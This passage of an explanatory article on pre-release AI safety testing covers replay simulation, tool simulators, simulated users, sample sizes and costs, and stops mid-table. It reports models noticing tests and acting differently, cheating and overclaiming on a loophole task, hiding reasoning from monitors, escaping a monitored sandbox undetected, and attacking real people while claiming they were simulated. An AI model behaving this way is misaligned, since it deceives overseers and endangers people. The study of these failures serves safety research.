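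A developer can check for part of this problem before release by replaying the current model on its own conversations. GPT-5.2's simulated rate of harassment was 37.6 per 100,000, while its real rate was 56.0. Raising the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same proportion would have moved it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. But the same correction would have made the forecast for sexual content worse, so it isn't reliable.

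Conversations also change over time. The typical category varied more from week to week within a single model's deployment than it did between one model and the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, which makes the comparison less reliable. The researchers had sampled from long periods to cover more situations, but they now think the most recent conversations may give better forecasts. In December, the refund shop would face the same choice between a log from the whole year, which contains more kinds of complaint, and last week's log, which contains more Christmas presents.

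### Why agents are harder to simulate

Unlike a chatbot's replies, an agent's actions change things outside the conversation. For example, a shop might replay a conversation from March in which a customer asked where a parcel was. The old agent looked it up and found it in a depot. The new agent looks it up in November and finds that it arrived eight months ago, so its answer differs for a reason unrelated to the model. If the new agent then pays a refund through the live system, the test costs the shop real money.

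Coding agents present the same problem on a larger scale, because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls, many of which depend on earlier ones. Rebuilding the exact state of every file and service is often impractical. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, as the accidents in cybersecurity tests showed.

Williams and colleagues therefore have a second model play the tools. When the agent issues a command, this tool simulator writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. They tried it on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 was the new model under test, and GPT-5.4 also played the tools. The simulator had four aids:

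- It could read the original record. If the new agent gives the same command as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including a failed connection. Such failures matter because unexpected tool errors often lead agents to misbehave. This aid is less useful once the new agent takes a different route.
- It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a sealed container. When a command needs nothing from outside, the simulator can run it there and return the actual result.
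- It could search a database of past tool calls and their responses to see what a particular tool's output normally looks like.
- It could look things up in network services through connections that do not allow changes.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model the start of a record followed by two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the aids, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one in 11.6% of cases. With all four aids, it did so in 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid improved realism on its own, and the gains were cumulative.

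The judge was also based on GPT-5.4, so a different or newer model might detect flaws that it missed. A simulation can also look real and still produce the wrong rate of misbehaviour. The researchers checked for this by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own records, and the simulated rates of misalignment roughly matched the real ones. This tested how well the simulation imitates a known model, which is easier than predicting a new model's behaviour. For GPT-5.5, the simulation forecast more misalignment in most categories than GPT-5.4 had shown.

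OpenAI had unusually good material for this because it had complete snapshots of the code and the users were its own employees. The refund shop could give a tool simulator last month's tool responses and, if it had kept one, a copy of the order database from the day of each conversation. But it has no snapshot of the courier's website or the customer's bank.

### Does the model notice the simulation?

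For chat, replay largely solves the problem of recognition that ordinary tests have. The researchers used GPT-5.2 both to write the replies and, in separate sessions, to look for signs of awareness. They also counted "metagaming", by which they mean any reasoning about how somebody is overseeing or scoring the model:

| Measure | Real conversations | Replay simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
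| GPT-5.2 classified the record as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| The reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The reasoning contained metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The 5% in real conversations seems to come mostly from people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Both kinds of conversation look like exams, and they carry over into the simulation with the rest.

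In this comparison, GPT-5.2 answered prefixes from its own conversations. In an actual forecast, the earlier replies come from the new model's predecessor, and a model that can recognise its own style might detect that it did not write them. The comparison does not cover that possibility, or newer models that are more likely to recognise tests.

Models' measured awareness of being tested has mostly risen, although the measurements use different methods. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) described an increase from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in an experimental model. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated. The highest figure comes from *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)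 in December 2026. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), repeats the figure.

The 96% is not comparable with the 5.1%, because AISI counted how often the model in a constructed test considered the possibility that it was being tested, whereas OpenAI asked a model to sort finished records. Considering that possibility also may not change what a model does. Anthropic looked for such an effect inside the model. According to cheema, internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the company's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. It is unclear from these readings whether the choice was better or worse than the one the model would otherwise have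 made.

Forkast reports that Apollo Research found explicit mentions of alignment tests in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% in a version of GPT-5.5. This drop is hard to interpret because the newer model may have suspected a test less often, or may have mentioned its suspicions less often.

An artificial test can make a model look safer than it is. According to Hobbhahn, covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being in a test, and decreased when they added it. peralice saw a similar pattern in Claude Fable 5.2. On a benchmark of planted temptations to cheat, the model cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model, Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with a loophole that nobody had planted as a temptation, and peralice's impression was that it lied and overclaimed about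 as much as Opus 5.5. The evidence is tentative, but it supports the case for replaying real conversations, since nobody planted most of the temptations in them.

Models can also do worse in safety tests than in real use, as six models did in the OpenAI study. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. A test writer who hides that it is a test but leaves a misleading hint about its purpose may therefore get a worse result than real use would give. OpenAI has begun to track this gap directly.

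Another weakness in the forecasts is that graders depend on what a model writes about its own thinking. In the OpenAI study, a reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicates that the claim is untrue. If a later model stops writing this down, the measured rate will fall even if the model deceives users just as often. AISI found that recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that the models were explicitly told to do this and that AISI gives no figure for how often it happens in real use.

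### Mock websites and documents

A new product has no logs to replay. Its developers can replay public collections of conversations instead, with larger errors, or they can build a fictional deployment. The shop's engineers could write 200 fictional orders, copy the payment page and the courier's website, and create fake receipts like those customers would send. They could then test abilities that appear in no log, such as changing a delivery address. But they would have to guess how often each situation occurs, so, as with a stress test, they could not estimate an overall failure rate.

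In a test of this kind, AISI researchers working on monitoring told models to try to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitoring program watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for models in earlier tests. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model, which was running without its safeguards, refused to try. Including them lowers the rate to about 16% of all runs. Neither figure estimates how often the model would try to escape from a real sandbox, because the researchers had told it to try.

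People can also excuse misbehaviour in a simulation by saying that the model knew nothing was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this excuse in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They ran a simulated version of the British cybersecurity test in which Mythos 5 had acted against real people. As in the original test, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

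The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model writes that it believes the situation is fake. This seems right, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones is dangerous. Good behaviour in a simulation is weaker evidence, since the model may have noticed it was being tested.

### Simulated users

Mock websites give an agent something to act on, but a realistic test often also needs a user for the agent to talk to. Testers often use another model as the user because it is cheap and can run without breaks, but it may not behave like the people it replaces.

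Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and asked them what they would do in a scenario and which conditions might explain the symptoms. Some participants could consult one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a health website.

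The chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3% when the researchers gave them the full scenarios. People who used the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better at choosing a response than the people without a chatbot, and worse at naming a condition.

In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but many users left it out of their answers. On average, a chatbot suggested 2.2 conditions. Only a third of these were right, and users were poor at picking the right one. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words,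 and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in the role of the patient. They gave it the scenario and told it to use lay language, invent no symptoms and consult the chatbot. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right response 57.3% of the time, well above the human results.

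The simulated patients also failed to show which scenarios would give people trouble, so testers could not correct the overestimate by subtracting a constant. The researchers fitted a line to predict the human score from the simulated one. A slope of 1 would mean that each extra point in the simulation goes with an extra point among people. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a response, depending on the chatbot, and around zero or slightly negative for naming conditions, with wide margins of error for the latter. The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten chose the right response or none did, while real people given the same scenario disagreed.

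This is because GPT-4o had the whole scenario in front of it and tended to pass on what mattered. A frightened person may forget to mention when the headache began, ask whether it could be stress, and accept a yes. The shop's simulated customers would probably also give more complete information than real ones. A model playing a customer who wants a refund for one of two parcels is likely to give the right order number, so the test would miss the shop's most common failure.

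All the models in this study date from 2024, and the researchers tried only one model and one set of instructions for simulating the patient. A current model given examples of real customers' messages might be better at imitating vague, forgetful or impatient people. Before relying on the failure rates it produces, testers would have to compare it with real people on the same task, as Bean and colleagues did. Simulated users can still help find faults that do not depend on human oddities. For instance, Nubank's simulated conversations exposed broken tool calls, which would fail however the customer phrased the request.

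Replay simulation largely avoids this problem because real people wrote all the user messages. But those users can't react to the new model, and much of what went wrong in the medical study happened when users reacted to the model.

### Trials with real people

Bean and colleagues conclude that developers of medical chatbots should test them with a varied group of real users before release. In their own controlled study, healthy participants only imagined having the symptoms. This protected them from harm but removed the fear and urgency of a real illness. The researchers suggest making the test conditions more realistic step by step once a system succeeds with written scenarios.

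A field trial puts the system to real use with a limited group. The refund shop could let its agent talk to 2% of its customers for a month, while an employee approves each payment before it goes out. The engineers would record both what the agent tried to pay and what the shop paid, so the employee's corrections would not hide the agent's failures. Customers would argue, misunderstand and come back the next day, and a replay can't reproduce any of that. OpenAI's limited internal release of its model for long-running tasks worked in a similar way.

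Such a trial exposes real people to a system that may be faulty, so it suits a refund agent much better than a model that might help somebody build a weapon. The employee also has to be able to stop the harm in time, as they can by rejecting a payment before it goes through. Bad medical advice can't be stopped once a patient has read it, so the shop's arrangement would require a clinician to check every reply from a medical chatbot first. The trial would then test the chatbot and the clinician together, which is a different service from the one the company plans to release.

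## How many runs does it take to find a rare failure?

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a rare failure if it has too few runs. If an agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. A failure that occurs on average once in 1,000 runs therefore has a 37% chance of never appearing in a test of 1,000 runs.

Testers who want a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure must bring the chance of seeing none down to 5%:

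(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Finding a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations with 95% probability therefore takes about 30 million runs. A service with 100 million conversations a day would average ten such failures a day.

The refund shop can apply the rule to the forged note, which works about 3 times in 100,000 conversations. The engineers would need to replay 100,000 conversations, two months' worth, to have a 95% chance of seeing the note work at least once.

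The rule also works in reverse. After n runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies it to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. A model that refuses them all probably has a failure rate below 0.57%, or 1 in 174. But a model that fails once in 1,000 requests would also refuse all 520 about 59% of the time.

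Kaur still thinks benchmarks have some value. Testers need only 299 runs to rule out a failure rate of 1%, and seven of the eight test suites in the study are large enough for that. But readers often can't do the calculation. In nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

An auditor may also miss a failure that appears only once. When Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed that their auditor would reliably recognise a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. On those assumptions, finding nothing ruled out only kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000. Ruling out a kind that occurs at rate p therefore takes about 20/p runs instead of 3/p.

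### Measuring a rate and comparing two models

Measuring how often a failure occurs takes more runs than finding it once. The standard error of a measured rate, which is the typical size of its random error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error e, which for rare failures is about 1/√(pn). Turned round, this gives the sample size:

n ≈ 1/(p·e²)

To estimate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with a relative standard error of 20%, testers need 250,000 runs, compared with 30,000 to see the failure once. Those runs would contain only about 25 failures, and the 95% confidence interval would still extend about 40% above and below the estimate. The shop's 40 wrong refunds in 5,000 conversations give a 95% interval of about 0.55% to 1.05% for the failure rate, so its forecast of 400 wrong refunds a month could be anything from 275 to 525 through chance alone.

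Comparing two models needs more runs again, because both measured rates contain random error and the difference between them is smaller than the larger rate. Kaur works out the sample for telling a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% one, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement and a 5% risk of seeing one that isn't there. It comes to 3,679 prompts for each model. AdvBench would detect such an improvement only 22.6% of the time. The same calculation for rarer failures gives the last column here:

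| Failure rate | Runs to see it once (95% chance) | Runs to measure it (20% standard error) | Runs per model to detect a halving (80% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 25,000 | 37,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.5 million | 3.7 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 250 million | 370 million |

A smaller improvement is much harder to detect. If an old model fails once in 10,000 runs and a new one fails 20% less often, testers need about 2.8 million runs of each to detect the difference. They can reduce that number by giving both models the same cases and looking only at those where the results differ. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses paired tests to compare settings for agents that operate a computer. Pairing helps most when the two models tend to fail on the same cases.

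### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a target that *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites as a model of explicit risk limits. By the 3/p rule, a tester would have to run software for 3 billion hours without a failure to show that it meets this target, or about 340,000 years on one computer. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that testing could not establish such reliability for life-critical software. They also rejected running several separately written versions side by side and multiplying their failure rates, because nobody could show that the versions would fail independently.

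In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, did the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe before release by test driving alone.

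Testers of language models can run thousands of copies of a model at once, but they pay for every run, and a test of an agent can take hours.

### Eight successes in a row

Users often need an agent to succeed every time, but agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they succeed. If an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs and the runs are independent, it has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9^8). Another agent with the same average might always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and always fail on the tenth, so it would succeed eight times in a row on 90% of the tasks. Testers have to divide their runs between repeating tasks, which finds the first agent's faults, and adding new tasks, which finds the second agent's.

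*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that serve simulated customers. In its retail tasks, an agent using GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single run, but succeeded in all eight runs on fewer than 25% of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard and the runs independent, that second figure would have been about 2%. The agent must therefore have succeeded much more reliably on some tasks than on others. Testing each task eight times also costs eight times as much (*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, 2026).

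Newer models are more capable, but their consistency has improved much less. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. Overall reliability rose only slightly over that period, although recent models broke fewer rules and judged their own chances of success better. Models that could solve a task often failed it on some runs, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Five runs are few for judging a single task, since an agent that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five.

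*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical work, includes more recent models. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash got every decision right in at least one of three attempts on 54% of the tasks, but in all three attempts on only 31%. On another group, GPT-6 Astra had no such gap. Inconsistency varies with the model and the kind of task, so testers can't correct for it by a standard amount.

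Repetition matters for safety too, because a model may refuse a harmful request nine times and comply the tenth. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four older or small models repeatedly on the same 90 prompts. With three samples per prompt, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B had almost the same safety score, 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. With 100 samples per prompt, they failed in 7.8% and 19.5% of replies. These failures include incoherent text and evasive answers without a clear refusal. Counting only harmful replies, the rates were 1.3% and 5.4%.

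Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides important differences, but the extra samples can't explain the whole contrast between the two tests. More samples make an average more precise without raising or lowering it, and both tests used the same prompts and randomness setting. The failures in the longer test correspond to scores of about 0.92 and 0.88, well below those in the short one, so the grading probably differed. The study is better evidence that failures can be intermittent than that three samples per prompt make a model look safer on average.

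### When runs depend on one another

The formulas count independent runs, and test cases often come in families. If an engineer writes 25 variations on one trick, an agent that resists the first will probably resist most of the others. Kaur gives a standard approximation for the number of independent cases that such a set is worth:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of cases in a family, and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With families of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. If none of them fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is then roughly 2% instead of 0.57%.

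Human attackers are an extreme case. When an expert tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each after seeing the last reply, Kaur counts that as one trial. The shop's 200 hostile runs came from three people, so they give little evidence of how a fourth attacker would do.

Attempts are also linked if an agent can keep what it achieved in earlier ones. Testers often divide a dangerous task into milestones and start the agent at each, because it so rarely completes the whole task. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a task with four milestones where the agent has failed all ten tests at each. They calculate how many further attempts it could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps each milestone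 it has passed. The same 40 failed tests may therefore offer little reassurance about an agent that saves its work.

### When the grader is wrong

Suppose a model fails in 0.01% of its replies. The grader catches every failure but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the good replies, which would be an excellent false-alarm rate in most other work. In a million replies, it flags 100 real failures and about 1,000 good replies. The measured failure rate is therefore 0.11%, eleven times the true rate. If a new model fails half as often, the measured rate falls only to 0.105%. More runs would make the measured rate more precise, but they would not remove the false alarms that inflate it.

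*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where an AI model flags posts that break the platform's rules. If 0.1% of what users see breaks a rule and the false-alarm rate is also 0.1%, about half of all flags are wrong. Pinterest therefore tunes its graders mainly to avoid false alarms, and staff check any sudden rise in violations before the company trusts it.

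Testers who know how often the grader errs can correct the result:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives the true 0.01%. But if the testers thought the false-alarm rate was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, they would get 0.02%, twice the right answer. To measure the false-alarm rate with a relative standard error of 2%, they would need about 2.5 million replies already known to be good. Having people read the 1,100 flagged replies and throw out the false alarms is far easier.

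Testers need more runs when the grader misses failures. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, the AI judge detected only about a fifth of the failure patterns. At that detection rate, if p is the failure rate per run, testers need about 15/p runs instead of 3/p for a 95% chance of at least one correct flag. If the grader flags nothing, no formula can recover the true rate, and people have to read a sample of the unflagged conversations.

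### When real use changes

Sample size calculations are also valid only if the test cases resemble what the system will meet after release. Kaur compared two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. A perfect result on such prompts, however many there are, sets no upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use. The benchmark prompts may be closer to what real attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

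Replaying real conversations avoids much of this problem, but testers looking for rare failures have to go further back in the logs. With 50,000 conversations a month, the shop needs six months of them to look for a failure that occurs once in 100,000, and some of those conversations will be about last season's products under an old refund policy. Testers can get more from recent logs by picking the riskiest conversations and correcting for that selection in their estimates. Without such a method, the shop would need 50 years of conversations to look for a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

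## How much money do these tests cost?

The bill for a test has a fixed part, which testers pay once, and a part that grows with the number of runs:

total cost = cost of building the test + number of runs × (computing per run + grading per run)

Building a test means paying experts to design it, recruiting people for comparison, constructing a realistic environment and containing the model inside it. One automated stress test cost $37, while a laboratory trial with human participants cost $1.9 million. The most detailed published prices are for capability benchmarks, which measure skill rather than safety. These prices can still be used to estimate the computing costs of a safety test, because an agent uses tokens in the same way in both kinds of test.

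### The price of a run

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in computing, or $1.84 each. The average run used about 115,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

Costs vary widely around the average. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. Scaffolds also affect the cost, because some make a model take many more steps than others. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* lists the cost of running one agent through a whole benchmark. The cost ranges from $0.31 to $180 for a set of airline customer-service tasks, and from $7.80 to $2,829 for GAIA, whose questions require both web searches and reasoning. Spending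 more doesn't reliably produce a better result. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent completed 40% of the tasks for $1,577 and another completed 42% for $171.

Testing a single agent costs far less than comparing nine models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of HAL's benchmarks at roughly $800. The $40,000 nine-model comparison covered only one pass through the tasks. Running each task eight times, to see how consistently the agents succeed, would cost about $320,000.

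At $1.84 a run, testers can put a price on the sample sizes that rare failures require. By the 3/p rule, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs takes 300,000 runs to find, which cost about $550,000. One that occurs once in 10 million takes 30 million runs, or about $55 million. Measuring a rate or comparing two models costs more:

| Failure rate | See it once (95% chance) | Measure it (20% standard error) | Detect a halving between two models (80% chance) |
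|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $5,500 | $46,000 | $136,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $550,000 | $4.6 million | $13.6 million |
| 1 in 10 million | $55 million | $460 million | $1.4 billion |

The last column includes the runs of both models. A developer that kept the old model's results would pay about half.

These prices are for agents doing fairly short tasks. A single chat reply is much cheaper. At one cent each, 30 million replies would cost $300,000. Testers also don't have to pay the whole sum again for each kind of failure, because they can search the same runs for many kinds. OpenAI, for example, graded its replayed conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

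### Grading, experts and comparison groups

Grading adds to the cost of PaperBench, a benchmark in which an agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. With OpenAI's o1 as the agent, the model fees are about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20. The results are graded on 8,316 criteria in total. A small model, o3-mini, can do the grading for $66 per paper, and the whole evaluation then costs about $9,500, including rented processors. If testers use o1 as the judge too, grading costs about $830 per paper, roughly twice the agent's model fees.

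Human review costs even more. In a recent comparison of AI agents with human researchers, METR assumed that skilled labour costs $150 an hour, according to The Decoder. At that rate, a person who spends five minutes on each record adds $12.50 to the price of a run, nearly seven times what HAL's average run cost. Having a model screen the records first can therefore save a lot of money. In the earlier example of a grader that flags 1,100 replies in a million, an expert could read the flagged replies for about $14,000, compared with $12.5 million for all of them.

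HAL's $40,000 doesn't include the labor of building it. Before HAL existed, setting up a single benchmark could take someone a week, which costs $6,000 at METR's rate, more than most of the benchmarks cost to run. Mistakes also add to the cost. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for runs on a customer-service benchmark when they found that test data had leaked into one of the scaffolds, and they had to exclude it from their analysis.

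Some tests also need people to do the same tasks as the AI, so that its score can be compared with human performance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that the organisation first estimates how long a human expert takes on each task, and that it may skip some models because of its limited capacity. For RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of research engineering, experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each. At $150 an hour, that labour would cost up to $85,000. Running an agent through the seven tasks once costs between $140 and $840. Testers can reuse the human results for the next model unless they need new tasks.

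### What safety tests cost

The price of a safety test depends mostly on how much of the work software can do. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) describes one of the cheaper stress tests. A program repeatedly changes a simulated user's personality to find one that makes the agent fail, while a judge model checks that the task stays the same. On one benchmark of conversations, this took 2.4 hours and the logged cost was $37.13. The tasks already existed, and both the user and the judge were models.

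Tests of hacking ability are also cheap per run. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs with a budget of up to 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular, a company that ran similar tests alongside AISI, paid from under $1 for an easy challenge to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. Testing becomes expensive because testers run many tasks several times each. At $10 a run, the 30 million runs that would find a one-in-10-million failure cost $300 million instead of $55 million.

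AISI's most demanding exercises take place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. One, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from breaking into a company's network to taking it over. A widely repeated estimate put each attempt by Claude Mythos Preview at $12,500. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* explains that this figure charges all 100 million tokens in the budget at the price for text the model writes, although text it reads is much cheaper. AISI later reported that a 100-million-token run with a Claude Opus 4 model cost roughly $85. Since AISI typically gives a recent model ten attempts, the computing would cost about $850. This doesn't include building the network, which took expert labour that AISI has not priced separately.

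The test environment can cost far more than running the tests. The unpublished software flaws that EquiStamp would need for its tougher cybersecurity benchmark cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, according to Axios. Ten of them would cost $500,000 to $1 million, or 12 to 25 times HAL's whole computing bill. They would also stop being useful for testing once the software's makers learned of them and fixed them. One AI company suggested to EquiStamp that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would save the purchase price, but it would put a model with hacking skills in contact with real systems, which is how the accidents described earlier happened.

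Secure containment rarely has its own published price. Part of the cost is for machines and the software to manage them. Kapoor and colleagues spread their runs over hundreds of virtual computers, and they call building the software that automatically set these up and took them down a significant engineering project. A dangerous model also needs monitoring and a second barrier, and saving money on these can be expensive later. After its accidents, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million flagged transcripts, which would have cost $92,000 even at one cent each.

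Testing how AI affects people requires a team rather than a computing budget. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gave Apart Research a $200,000 grant for a six-month task force. The task force is testing models for manipulation on behalf of the EU AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI.

### A $1.9 million trial

A trial of biological risk with human participants cost far more. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work that producing a virus requires. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 with safety filters off, and the other could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants could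 attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked without instruction in a laboratory with biosafety equipment, on harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

According to METR (2026), the trial cost $1.9 million and took the full attention of a four-person team for over a year. That is about $12,400 per participant, or $84 for each hour a participant spent in the laboratory. The money covered hourly pay and bonuses, safety training, materials and a fully equipped laboratory. It also paid for staff to collect and mix the samples, so that the people judging the results couldn't tell which group they came from. About half the participants were there only for comparison.

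Only 5.2% of the group with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. The researchers had planned for 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A later analysis of all the tasks was somewhat reassuring, as it suggested that models raised the success rate by a factor of 1.4 on average and probably by no more than 2.6. Although this trial was the largest of its kind, the next one may need more people or more time.

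METR argues that cost is less of a barrier to such trials than people assume. For comparison, it estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of expert questions, cost $0.4 million to create, and that LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million. Developers can reuse a benchmark on every new model, but models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks, so these benchmarks can no longer rule out danger. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model for participants to use adds relatively little to the total. METR thinks people who can organise such a trial are scarcer than the money to pay for it.

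### Why realism raises the price

Real tasks are often long, which means they use more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time a skilled person needs for software and hacking tasks with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve them. One-minute tasks took thousands of tokens and one-hour tasks took millions. Tasks that would take a person a week require billions. At the price of AISI's cyber-range runs, $0.85 per million tokens, one attempt that uses a billion tokens costs $850. Fifty such tasks with ten attempts at each would cost $425,000. In its comparison of agents with human researchers, METR allowed models to spend up to $10,000 on one research task.

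Testers usually cap the token budget to keep costs down. The cap cuts off the longest tasks first, so a failure may mean only that the agent ran out of budget. Agents needed budgets above 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of AISI's short hacking tasks. The Last Ones is a longer task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a larger budget, Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts.

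Models appear much more capable when they are given more tokens per task. AISI estimated the time horizon of the best current models on hacking tasks, meaning the length of task they complete 80% of the time. It was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend across models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A developer who tested only at 2.5 million tokens would therefore underestimate both what a model can do and how quickly models are improving.

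A cheap test can make a dangerous model look safe by giving it too few tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds at 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That difference could decide whether the developer has to add stronger safeguards. The larger budget would not deter a real attacker either. Twenty hours of expert labour cost $3,000 at METR's rate, so a criminal who can get the same work from a model for $85 an attempt can afford to fail many times.

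More tokens don't help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than published tests usually allow and measured the average improvement on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
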